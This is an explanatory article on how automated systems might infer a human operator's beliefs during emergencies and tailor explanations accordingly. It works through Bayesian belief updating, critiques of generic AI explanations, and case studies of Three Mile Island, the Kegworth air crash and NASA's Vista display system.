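# Modelling a human operator's beliefs so that an automated system can explain itself during emergencies

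## What it means to model an operator's beliefs

An operator, such as a pilot, flight controller or power plant shift engineer, is the person responsible for controlling or supervising a technical system. When something fails, the operator has to work out the cause from instruments that may be incomplete or contradictory. Automated systems can also diagnose the failure, and may disagree with the operator. Modelling an operator's beliefs means giving the automated system an estimate of what the operator thinks is happening, so that its explanations, advice or displays can take that view into account. The subject draws on psychology, human factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines) and explainable AI, which develops methods for showing why an AI system produced a particular output.

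Suppose an alarm signals low flow in a cooling pipe. The engineer on duty thinks a faulty sensor is very likely, a failed pump possible and a leak very unlikely. These probabilities make up the engineer's *belief state*, though the engineer may never put numbers to them. If the pump has failed, the engineer's leading explanation is a *false belief*, a belief about the situation that does not match the facts. It is also a *wrong diagnosis*, a false belief about the cause of a fault. The system's estimate of what the engineer believes, knows and is likely to do is a *user model*, which can also be wrong.

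Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to other people and use these to predict their behaviour. *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, describes a well-known false-belief test of this ability. A child watches Sally hide a marble in her basket and go for a walk, after which Anne moves the marble to her own basket. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. Children aged three or four almost always fail, while those aged six to nine almost always pass.

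Adults use the same ability when they explain things to each other. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) gives the example of three housemates whose floor is wet because rain came through a hole in the roof. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain, while Tom saw the rain but has been away and doesn't know about the hole. Mary knows both facts, so she tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole. Each gets a *tailored explanation*, one that addresses what that person probably believes. A *generic explanation* is the same for everyone, and here it would mention both the rain and the hole.

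### Intention, awareness and diagnosis

A system may try to infer what an operator intends to do, how much of the situation they have taken in, or what they think the fault is. It can be right about intention or awareness and still miss that the operator has the wrong diagnosis. In the cooling example, the system might correctly infer that the engineer is about to reduce the plant's load. An engineer who thinks the pump has failed would do that, but so would a cautious engineer who blames the sensor.

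The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts Mica Endsley's definition of *situation awareness*, which is standard in human factors research. It consists of perceiving the elements of a situation (level one), comprehending their meaning (level two) and projecting their status into the near future (level three). An engineer who has read the flow gauge but wrongly dismissed it as faulty has perceived the reading but misunderstood what it means. A system that only tracks which instruments the engineer has looked at will miss this error. To detect it, the system must estimate the engineer's diagnosis.

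Some authors use "belief state" in a sense other than this diagnostic one. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines it as level-one situation awareness: which objects a person thinks are in a building, and where.

### The loop in four steps

A system that fits its explanations to an operator's beliefs has to do four things, and to keep doing them as the emergency develops:

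1. Estimate the true state of the plant, aircraft or rescue site.
2. Estimate what the operator believes that state to be.
3. Choose what to say or show, given the difference between the two estimates.
4. Check whether the operator's belief has moved.

The robot that Kolb and colleagues built comes close to this loop in a domestic setting. In their simulated scenario, a person comes home to find that most objects in the house have moved, walks through the rooms, and then wants to start an activity such as cooking. The robot follows the person for about a minute, maintaining its own map of the objects from a colour-and-depth camera (step one). Whenever it sights the person, it estimates their direction of gaze from the hips and shoulders, reconstructs a likely path since the last sighting, works out which objects were visible along that path, and copies those objects' positions into a second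 map, which represents the person's beliefs (step two). It then lists the objects whose positions differ between the two maps by more than a set distance, and a language model picks out those relevant to the activity so that the robot can mention them (step three). Kolb and colleagues scored the selected objects against a hand-made list of what each activity requires, which tests the choice of message but not how the message would affect a person's beliefs. Because the second map is copied from the first, a misplaced object in the robot's own map also leads to a mistaken estimate of the person's beliefs.

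Shvo and colleagues formalise the loop in logic. A discrepancy exists when one party believes a statement and the other believes its negation. A message explains a statement to a recipient if, after revising their beliefs to include the message, the recipient believes the statement and their beliefs remain consistent. Older logical accounts added the explanation to the recipient's existing beliefs without revising them, so those accounts could not cover someone whose starting beliefs contradict the truth. Shvo and colleagues also define a weaker kind of success, in which the recipient only stops ruling the statement out. For an engineer convinced that a sensor is faulty, no longer ruling out the pump might be enough to prompt the right check.

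Step four needs some care, because a persuasive message does harm if it moves the engineer from a correct belief to the system's wrong diagnosis. Following a system's advice when it is wrong is called *overreliance*. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about sixty papers, describes how it hampers people who are supposed to oversee an AI system's weaknesses. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. A fair test of the loop therefore measures whether the operator's belief moved closer to the facts rather than to the system's output.

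### Two formulas

Steps two and three both rest on Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. The first formula describes how an operator updates on displayed evidence:

b(h | E) ∝ P(E | h) · b(h)

Here h is a possible explanation of the fault, E is the evidence on the display, b(h) is the probability the operator gives h before seeing E, and P(E | h) is how probable the operator thinks E would be if h were true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one multiplies the two terms for each explanation and then rescales the results to add up to one.

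The starting belief matters, as an invented example shows. Leaving the leak aside, suppose the display shows a temperature rise that has a probability of 0.8 if the pump has failed and 0.1 if the sensor is faulty. Someone who initially thought the two faults equally likely would now put the probability of pump failure at 89 per cent. An engineer who began at 10 per cent for the pump would reach 47 per cent and still slightly favour the sensor fault. A second, independent reading of the same strength would bring that engineer to 88 per cent.

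The likelihoods in the formula are also the operator's own, and they may differ from the system's. An engineer who suspects a fault common to all the instruments might think the temperature reading fairly probable (0.6) even with a healthy pump, and would then move only from 10 to 13 per cent. A message about the temperature sensor's independence would then be more useful than repeating its reading. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) applies a related scheme to explanations of AI outputs. It proposes that people project their own beliefs onto the AI and then adjust them in response to an explanation. These beliefs are about how the AI will classify something, whereas an operator's diagnosis is about the plant.

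The second formula runs from behaviour back to belief, and a system needs it because it cannot observe a diagnosis directly:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) · P(belief)

Researchers call this approach Bayesian theory of mind, or inverse planning. They model how a person with given beliefs and goals would act, then invert the model to find which beliefs and goals best explain the observed actions. The model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) jointly infers what a person believes, wants and has perceived, because an action depends on all three. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by setting the probability that a person takes action a, given belief b and goal g, proportional to exp(−β · Q), where Q is the estimated cost of reaching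 the goal by the best plan that starts with a, computed from the state the person believes the world is in. The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the action with the lowest Q. They almost always do when β is high, and they act at random when it is near zero.

The inference is uncertain because different beliefs can produce the same action. Suppose the engineer would reduce the load with probability 0.9 if they believed the pump had failed, and with probability 0.7, out of caution, if they blamed the sensor. If the system initially considers the two beliefs equally likely, seeing the load fall raises its estimate that the engineer blames the pump to only 56 per cent. Bypassing the sensor would be much stronger evidence. If the engineer would do that with probability 0.6 when blaming the sensor and 0.02 when blaming the pump, seeing it would move an even estimate to 97 per cent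 for the sensor, but by then the engineer has already acted on the mistake.

*Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) states that the principle of rationality keeps the number of candidate explanations manageable. This principle assumes that people act optimally given what they believe and want, which is less reliable in an emergency. If a tired operator presses the wrong button, an action that no sensible belief predicts, a model that assumes rational behaviour may infer a strange belief to explain the slip.

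Human observers also find the task hard. Li and colleagues recorded players searching a simulated collapsed building for victims, and asked 50 online workers to watch clips and predict what the player would do next. On yes-or-no questions, the observers were right 56.0 per cent of the time about whether a player would treat the victim in view, and 31.2 per cent of the time about whether a player would enter a room. Li and colleagues give forgetting as one reason. A player who no longer remembers searching a room may go back to it, and their earlier behaviour does not reveal the false belief. They also warn evaluators of such systems that many different models of a player's mind may predict the same action, so accurate predictions do not establish that the attributed beliefs are correct.

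### The neutral user assumption and its critics

Most AI explanation methods do not use a model of the user. LIME, a widely used method, lists the input features that weighed most in a model's output, such as the words that led a filter to flag a comment. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to assign each feature a share of the output. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers often design such methods to be independent of the user, generally for flexibility. This design suits a recipient who has no diagnosis of their own, has enough time, is willing to read, and is interested in how the model works. The assumption that recipients are like this can be called the "neutral user assumption". Designers seldom state it, and different critics have attacked different parts of it.

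Assuming that the recipient has no prior diagnosis conflicts with how people explain things to one another. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 social science publications and concluded that people fit explanations to what they think the listener believes, and that listeners usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Most work in explainable AI instead relied on researchers' intuitions about what a good explanation is. Prior beliefs also distort tests of explanations. Researchers often evaluate explanations of language-processing models by asking people to predict the model's decisions. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that this is easier when the model agrees with what people expect, so a high score may owe little to the explanation. When an operator has a wrong diagnosis, a correct explanation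 will clash with what the operator expects. Bove and colleagues write that in such clashes experts may doubt an accurate prediction, and that people tend to ignore information that contradicts beliefs formed by experience.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) finds that time pressure changes how different forms of AI assistance compare, and notes that earlier comparisons had measured only accuracy. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, cite evidence that hurried people comply more with an AI's suggestions, whatever the quality of the explanation. If that holds for operators, even a good explanation may fail to protect them from bad advice in an emergency.

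The same two authors question whether people want explanations at all. Drawing on a psychological theory by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, they argue that people seek information when they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding, but that they judge all three badly. Someone who already feels sure of the answer will regard an explanation as redundant. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want from AI explanations, some participants did not look at the reasons for a prediction when it matched their expectation. In a control room, this means that an operator who shares the system's wrong diagnosis is likely to skip the explanation that might expose it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, goes further and calls the assumption that people will engage with recommendations and explanations "unfounded". Miller recounts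 a study in which expert board-game players largely ignored an AI assistant's recommendations, and adding explanations did not help.

An engineer who sees a pipe's temperature rising wants to know what is heating the pipe, which casts doubt on the remaining assumption, that operators are interested in how the model works. Miller's later paper distinguishes two reasoning tasks, using medicine as the example. Explainable AI tries to explain the AI's diagnosis, but the doctor has to explain the patient's symptoms. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in lending, where "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from why the applicant is not creditworthy. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that "explanation" in the field generally refers to how a model works and not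 to how the world works.

This last criticism has limits. Developers, auditors and operators deciding whether to trust a model do need to know how it works. They need a *faithful explanation*, one that reports the system's actual grounds for its output. An explanation about the pump could be clear, well targeted and persuasive without being faithful. The critics' evidence is also only indirect for trained crews in an emergency. Several of these works are position papers, and some of the experiments they rely on tested general participants on everyday tasks.

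### The case for generic explanations

Generic explanations have advantages even if no operator is neutral. They are simple to produce, and because everyone on a shift sees the same text, a crew can discuss it and operators can learn in training what to expect. Generic explanations are also easier to test. A plant with ten possible faults needs ten of them, but if the operator may hold any of ten diagnoses, a fully tailored set has a hundred combinations of fault and diagnosis to check. Martens and colleagues, who favour fitting explanations to their recipients, concede that adaptable systems pose significant design and computational challenges.

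The main advantage of a generic explanation is that it doesn't require guessing what the listener believes. Shvo and colleagues use the wet floor example to show how such guesses go wrong. If Mary forgets that Bob knows about the hole, she tells him more than he needs, which does little harm. If she confuses him with Tom, she tells him only about the hole, and he still doesn't understand why the floor is wet. If she wrongly assumes that he already knows about the floor, she tells him nothing. The generic message, that it rained and there is a hole, would have worked in every case. It is longer, though, and while Bob has time for it at breakfast, an operator may not during an alarm.

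Some experimental evidence also counts against personalising explanations, though it concerns traits rather than beliefs. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, had 149 people review comments that an AI had classified as toxic or harmless, with LIME explanations of each classification. They tested whether participants' age, gender, experience and personality were related to their engagement, understanding and trust. Only age and openness were related to how well people actually understood the system. This is a good reason to doubt explanations adjusted to personality, but it does not settle whether to adjust them to an operator's diagnosis, which directly affects how the operator interprets the evidence and can change within minutes.

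A system can also respond to an operator's diagnosis without inferring it. Miller's "evaluative AI" leaves the hypotheses to the person and supplies evidence for and against each one. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this method. People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than with recommendations or with explanations alone, but showed slightly more under-reliance than with recommendations. Miller intends the method for decisions where people have time to explore their options, which many emergencies do not allow.

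Whether inferring the operator's beliefs is worth the risk depends on how often the user model is right and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose that, compared with a generic message, a tailored message does G more good when the model is right and L more harm when it is wrong. Tailoring then helps on average only if the probability that the model is right exceeds L/(G + L). If L is three times G, the model has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

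## Three Mile Island: a wrong diagnosis in the control room

The most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The trained, licensed operators wrongly believed that the cooling system held too much water, and they had little time to correct the mistake. They cut back the pumps that would have replaced the lost water, and part of the fuel melted. No system at the plant tried to infer what the operators believed or to explain anything to them, so we need thought experiments to consider what such a system might have achieved.

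The plant's behaviour is well documented. Rogovin and Frampton reconstructed the sequence of events from computer output, automatic recordings, logs and the operators' statements in *Three Mile Island*, their report of a special inquiry for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For the same inquiry's *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) built a full-scale mock-up of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions during the first 150 minutes. The evidence for the crew's beliefs is weaker because it consists mostly of what they remembered after they knew the outcome.

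### The accident as a history of beliefs

In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. A connected tank called the pressurizer holds water at the bottom and steam at the top, and the steam keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure rises too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens. A second valve on the same line, the block valve, lets operators close the line if the relief valve fails to shut. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, so crews relied on the level in the pressurizer.

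The accident began when the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The reactor's water heated up, and about three seconds later the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut down automatically and the pressure fell. The relief valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. Its light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the power that opened it. The power was off, so the light was too, and the crew concluded that the valve had shut and left the block valve open.

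At about two minutes, the low pressure triggered two large emergency pumps, which pushed about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the circuit, a process called high-pressure injection. The pressure was still falling, but the level in the pressurizer was rising, and the crew trusted the level. Edward Frederick, one of the two control-room operators, later testified that the rising level made him think the injection was excessive and that the plant would soon "go solid", meaning that water would fill the whole circuit and leave no cushion of steam. Within about two and a half minutes he had shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The circuit was now losing more water than it gained.

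Five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure was so low that water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed liquid water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the level there rose further even as the circuit grew shorter of water. The crew took the higher level as another sign of too much water and began draining the circuit through its normal outlet.

Eight minutes into the accident, the crew found a real fault. Emergency water was not reaching the steam generators because two valves that should have been open were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed. Craig Faust, the other control-room operator, opened them. According to Rogovin and Frampton, the delay in supplying water did not appreciably affect the course of the accident, but the discovery took up the crew's attention while the relief valve kept leaking.

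At 25 minutes an operator asked the plant computer for the temperature of the pipe downstream of the relief valve. Escaping steam was keeping the pipe hot. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F (110°C), but the recorded values reached 285°F (141°C). One plant procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and another told operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But a valve on that line had been leaking slightly before the accident, and Zewe had seen the pipe at about 200°F in ordinary operation. He thought the relief valve had opened only briefly and the pipe was still hot from that. When the inquiry's analysts later reran the accident on computer models, changing only the block valve's closure to 25 minutes, the core stayed cool and the fuel was undamaged.

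Shortly after five o'clock, the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared that the pumps would break, so they shut them down in two stages, 73 and 100 minutes into the accident. This stopped the forced flow of water through the core. The water around the top of the core later boiled away, and that part of the core overheated.

The operators closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, and this stopped the leak. It is unclear whose idea this was. Leland Rogers, who represented the plant's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, remembered asking on a conference call whether the block valve was shut. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew had closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. Rosztoczy (2019), in *Root causes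 of the Three Mile Island accident*, writes that the crew had by then learned that the relief valve was stuck open. Their later actions suggest that they did not grasp what this meant for the water in the reactor. They waited almost an hour before turning injection back up, and they kept it up for only 18 minutes. The injection system started automatically several times over the first 16 hours. Rogovin and Frampton found that the operators reduced the flow each time because they still relied on the pressurizer level to judge how much water was in the reactor.

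### Why the belief was reasonable

Babcock & Wilcox had analysed how the plant would respond to leaks of various sizes, down to an opening of about 0.1 square feet. Smaller leaks had milder consequences, and the engineers assumed this trend would continue, according to Rosztoczy, a former regulator who had also managed safety analysis at a rival designer. The relief valve's opening was about two square inches, roughly a seventh of the smallest size they had studied. They also had not analysed a leak of any size at the top of the pressurizer. The training courses and simulators did not cover what the designers had not analysed, even though relief valves had already failed to close seven times at Babcock & Wilcox plants.

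This gap mattered because, unlike any other leak, a steam leak at the top of the pressurizer makes the pressure fall and the water level rise. Adams (2014), in *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle*, notes that designers, regulators and trainers all expected a leak to make both fall. Instructors had also warned operators strongly against letting the pressurizer fill completely with water. The crew therefore had a rule for responding to a high level but knew of no accident that matched both readings.

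We can illustrate how much depended on this gap by putting invented numbers into the formula for how operators update on displayed evidence. Suppose the crew initially think "system overfull" and "leak" are equally likely. They give falling pressure a probability of 0.2 if the system is overfull and 0.95 if there is a leak, so this reading favours a leak. They give a rising level a probability of 0.9 if the system is overfull but only 0.02 if there is a leak, because no leak they have studied behaves that way. If the two readings count as independent evidence, the crew end up 90 per cent sure that the system is overfull. If their training had covered leaks at the top of the pressurizer, and they therefore gave a rising level a probability of 0.9 under "leak" as well, the same readings would leave them only 17 per cent sure.

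An earlier incident shows that operators with this training could still find the right answer. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did. His crew made the same wrong diagnosis and took the same first steps. After about 20 minutes, Adams writes, Derivan looked at the readings afresh and realised that a leak from the steam space would explain them. The crew closed off the valve and restored injection. Their task was easier in one respect, because the reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power and had much less heat to remove.

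News of this did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Devanney, in a newsletter hostile to the industry's official line, says that Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested in a November 1977 memo that the company tell its customers, and that colleagues responsible for training and procedures dismissed the suggestion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own historian, whom Adams quotes, lists the failure to circulate information about such precursors among the main causes of the accident.

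Investigators and commentators disagree about whether the crew were at fault. Rogovin and Frampton call the reduction of injection "clearly the primary cause" of the fuel damage. Malone and colleagues accept that the operators made errors but attribute them to equipment, displays, procedures and training, and add that the training complied fully with government standards. Adams considers cutting the injection no error, given what the crew had learned. Rosztoczy attributes the root causes to the design but thinks the crew could have recognised the leak from the hot pipe and other signs. The supervisor's success at Davis-Besse supports Rosztoczy on this point, though one case is weak evidence of how often a trained crew would recognise the leak.

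### Why more alarms did not help

More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. One shift supervisor said the panel had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, even in normal operation. Faust later said the alarm panel "wasn't giving us any useful information". Malone and colleagues found that the alarms were not colour-coded or ranked by priority, and that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels.

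A better layout might have made the important signals easier to find, but the crew also had to connect them to a leak. At 11 minutes an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, which houses the reactor. By 20 minutes neutron readings were higher than normal, because steam was displacing water in the core. The temperature and pressure in the building were also climbing, and the operators responded by switching on coolers and fans without revising their view of the cause.

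The pipe temperature shows how a warning can become weak evidence. Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose the crew think a hot pipe has a probability of 0.9 if the relief valve is leaking badly and 0.7 if it has shut, since the pipe is often hot anyway. The reading then lowers their confidence in "overfull" only from 90 to 88 per cent. Ten independent clues of the same strength would lower it to 43 per cent, but only if somebody kept a running total instead of explaining away each clue as it came.

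George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about a quarter to five and saw at once that something was odd, because he had never known the level to be so high while the pressure was low. That combination pointed to the relief valve, but he did not know what it meant either.

Sometimes the evidence seems to confirm a wrong diagnosis. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) describes how a fan blade broke in the aircraft's left engine on 8 January 1989, on a flight from London to Belfast. The airframe shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. They blamed the right engine and throttled it back within about 20 seconds. The shuddering stopped at once, most probably because they had also disconnected the autothrottle, which allowed the damaged left engine to settle. The pilots took this as proof and shut down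 the healthy engine. Neither noticed that the left engine's vibration indicator stayed at its maximum for about three minutes, and nobody told them that cabin attendants had seen flames on the left. The commander later began to review what had happened, but was interrupted by a radio call and never resumed. The left engine lost power on the approach to East Midlands Airport, and 47 people died.

### Inferring the diagnosis from the throttled pumps

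An automated system at Three Mile Island could have treated the crew's own actions as evidence of what they believed. Suppose it considers two possible beliefs, "system overfull" and "leak", and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. It estimates that a crew would throttle the injection with probability 0.9 if they believed the system was overfull, and with probability 0.05 if they believed there was a leak. All these numbers are invented. When the crew throttle the injection, the formula that runs from behaviour back to belief gives:

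P(overfull | throttling) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

The system could have drawn this conclusion within five minutes of the start of the accident, more than two hours before anyone closed the block valve. Throttling is strong evidence because an operator who held the other belief would do the opposite.

The result depends on the assumed probabilities, and even more on which beliefs the system considers. A crew worried about going solid might cut the injection even if they suspected a small leak. If the probability of that is 0.3 instead of 0.05, the probability of "overfull" drops to 75 per cent. Some of the crew may also have had no settled diagnosis and followed the rule about the pressurizer level. If the system adds this as a third possibility, gives all three the same starting probability and assumes that rule-followers would also throttle the injection with probability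 0.9, it assigns 49 per cent to "overfull" and 49 per cent to "no diagnosis". The system can tell from the action that the crew are not treating the event as a leak, but not how firmly they believe anything else.

The step before this one, estimating the true state of the plant, is also difficult. An automated diagnosis system built in 1979 would probably have relied on the designer's safety analysis, which did not include a leak at the top of the pressurizer. It might have reached the same wrong diagnosis as the crew, and any explanation it gave would then have reinforced their mistake.

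### An alarm and a message compared

A generic alarm would read "Relief line temperature high", which the crew already knew and had an explanation for. A system that had the right diagnosis and had inferred the crew's might instead address their reasoning: "The relief-valve light shows power to the valve, not its position. A leak at the top of the pressurizer makes the level rise while pressure falls. Close the block valve and restore injection."

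The first sentence removes the crew's reason for thinking the valve had shut, and the second addresses their reason for thinking the system was full. In the invented example, the hot pipe lowered the crew's confidence in their diagnosis from 90 to 88 per cent. If they accepted the second sentence of the message, their confidence would fall from 90 to 17 per cent without any new reading, because the message changes how they interpret the existing readings. It is unknown whether a tired crew would have read the message among a hundred alarms, or believed it when it contradicted their training.

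The two instructions carry different risks. If the relief valve had been shut, closing the block valve would have done little harm, because separate safety valves still protected the circuit. Increasing the injection into a circuit that really was full could have damaged it. An automated system uncertain of its own diagnosis, or of the crew's, could therefore recommend closing the block valve much sooner than it could recommend more injection.

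A better instrument might have made the message unnecessary. According to a reader's comment on Devanney's newsletter, which cites the official inquiry, operators at the Beznau plant in Switzerland found the same fault in about three minutes because their control room had an indicator of the valve's actual position. The comment is a weak source for the timing, but with such an indicator operators can see that a valve is open and do not have to infer it from a light that shows something else.

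### Procedures keyed to symptoms

Three Mile Island had a suitable procedure for a small leak, which required operators to leave the injection running until pressure and level had recovered. But a crew had to recognise the leak before they would use the procedure. Malone and colleagues concluded that the plant's emergency procedures gave operators no systematic method of diagnosis. The change that followed Davis-Besse had a similar weakness. As Devanney describes it, operators were to make sure there was no leak from the pressurizer, such as a stuck-open relief valve, before stopping the injection pumps. That would have pointed operators to the right place, but those who trusted the light would have thought they had already checked.

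After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required US plants to rewrite their emergency procedures. The new procedures tie operators' main actions to symptoms, which are measurable conditions of the plant, so that a crew can protect the core before knowing what has failed. Operators check a short list of safety functions, including whether the chain reaction has stopped, water is cooling the core and the heat can be carried away.

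The rule for injection, for example, depends on the subcooling margin, which is the gap between the water's boiling point at the current pressure and its actual temperature. The boiling point falls with pressure, from about 340°C at the reactor's normal pressure to about 290°C at half that pressure. If the margin is too small, the operators keep injecting water, whatever they think the cause is. At Three Mile Island the margin had fallen to zero by five and a half minutes into the accident. A crew following this rule could have saved the core while still believing that the system was overfull. In the simulations that Rogovin and Frampton report, full injection prevented fuel damage even when the emergency water did not reach the steam generators for an hour.

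Such procedures require neither a correct diagnosis nor a user model, so they have the main advantages of generic explanations. They can also cover combinations of faults that nobody has analysed, as long as the same action is safe for all of them. A system that models operators' beliefs would have to improve on these procedures, which is harder than improving on the alarm panel of 1979.

The approach still depends on choosing the right symptoms. In a sense, the crew at Three Mile Island were already following a symptom rule, to keep the pressurizer level within limits, but the level was the wrong symptom to watch. The approach also depends on operators taking the rules seriously. The instruction to close the block valve when the pipe reached 130°F needed no diagnosis and would have ended the leak, but the pipe had exceeded that temperature so often that the crew no longer treated it as a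 warning.

Keeping the core covered also does not repair the fault. The tank that supplies the injection pumps eventually runs low, and operators then have to recirculate the water collected in the building's sump. They eventually have to find the leak, so plants combine symptom rules with procedures for particular accidents. In other emergencies, the first action depends on the cause. Pilots with one damaged engine have to know which one it is before shutting one down. At Kegworth, the symptom the pilots could feel disappeared when they throttled back the wrong engine.

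## Vista: choosing what Space Shuttle flight controllers see

In 1991 a team from NASA and the aerospace company Rockwell began a project called Vista to ease an overload similar to the one at Three Mile Island, where the crew faced more alarms than they could read. Flight controllers at Mission Control in Houston monitored the Space Shuttle's engines through a stream of sensor readings. Vista's software diagnosed faults and chose how much data to show them about each part of the propulsion system. Its designers also derived a formula that makes this choice depend on what a particular controller would believe and do. The controllers were trained and had very little time, but Vista selected data rather than composing explanations, and its designers describe no real emergency in which a controller had a wrong diagnosis.

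### Continuing or halting a burn

The Shuttle fired two large engines to enter orbit, change orbit and return to Earth. Engineers call each firing a burn. If an engine seemed to be failing, the controllers had to decide whether to continue the burn, halt it or switch to a backup configuration. As Horvitz and Barry (1995) explain in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, while halting too early could force it to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere.

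Waiting was also dangerous. An expert estimated for the team how the probability of an explosion would change the longer a burn continued after a propellant failure. Horvitz and Barry therefore let the value of an outcome, its *utility*, depend on the action a, the true fault h and the time t at which someone acts. Given evidence E, the expected utility of an action averages over the possible faults:

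EU(a, t) = Σ P(h | E) · u(a, h, t)

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe a first prototype that listed the possible faults twice, ranked once by probability and once by probability multiplied by the cost of delay. In an invented example, a fault with a probability of 70 per cent and a delay cost of 10 scores 7 on the second list, while a fault with a probability of 20 per cent and a delay cost of 100 scores 20, so the less likely fault needs attention first.

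Delay is also a reason to show less. The old main screen put data on every engine in one crowded layout, and controllers who suspected a problem called up further screens filled with tables of numbers. A computer can easily display another reading, but a person needs time to read it. The designers cited psychological studies in which people could keep only five to nine items in mind at once, and only two in distracting surroundings.

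### Faults in the engine and faults in its sensors

Vista diagnosed faults with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. The software used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each fault from the sensor readings. In each engine, for example, a tank of helium keeps the fuel and oxidizer under pressure, and two sensors measure the helium. In the network, each reading depends on the true pressure and on whether that sensor works. The experts who helped build the networks also knew how particular sensors fail. A sensor might produce a regular wave, or show an increase in a quantity that can only decrease.

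Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a helium leak is 1 per cent before any sensor is read, and that each sensor gives the wrong reading 1 per cent of the time. One low reading raises the probability of a leak to 50 per cent. A low reading from a second sensor raises it to 99 per cent, while a normal reading returns it to 1 per cent. At Three Mile Island, the crew treated the relief-valve light as if it showed the position of the valve itself. A network with separate entries for the valve, its power supply and its light would have kept a stuck valve among the possible explanations, if its designers had included that possibility.

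*Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes the second version, Vista-II. It reports that experienced controllers found most diagnoses fairly straightforward, but that anyone would struggle if an earlier instrument failure had disabled many of the main sensors. In that case the network relies on secondary sensors and the prior probabilities of the faults. The team got these probabilities, and the utilities, by surveying all the controllers responsible for the burns.

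Vista-II also let controllers set a confidence level above which it stopped updating its diagnosis. The designers added this because some faults produce a clear pattern at first and later resemble a different fault. However, the system would also keep a wrong diagnosis if it passed that confidence level.

### What a reading is worth to an ideal decision maker

Horvitz and Barry wanted to calculate whether showing an extra piece of data would improve a decision. They began with an ideal decision maker who reasons exactly as the expert network does, which they call the gold-standard model. Let F be all the data the computer has, E the data already on the screen, and e the item it might add. The calculation has three steps:

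1. Find the action a*(E) that looks best from the screen alone, by maximising Σ P(h | E) · u(a, h).
2. Find the action a*(E + e) that looks best once e is on the screen too.
3. Score both actions using everything the computer knows, V(a) = Σ P(h | F) · u(a, h), and take the difference.

The result is the *expected value of revealed information*:

EVRI = V(a*(E + e)) − V(a*(E))

If the new item leaves the best action unchanged, its value is zero, however striking the reading looks. EVRI differs from the usual value of information in decision theory, which applies before anyone knows a test's result. With EVRI, the computer already has the reading, but the person hasn't seen it yet.

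EVRI can be negative, because a reading can mislead someone who sees it without context. Suppose one helium sensor wrongly reads low and the other correctly reads normal. Showing only the low reading would raise an ideal decision maker's probability of a leak from 1 to 50 per cent, and might cause them to halt a healthy burn.

The second measure, the *net expected value of revealed information*, includes reading time. If t(E) is the time needed to read the data on the screen, the two actions now come at different moments, and their utilities change accordingly:

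NEVRI = V(a*(E + e), t(E + e)) − V(a*(E), t(E))

An extra item is worth showing only if the improvement in the decision outweighs the cost of making it later.

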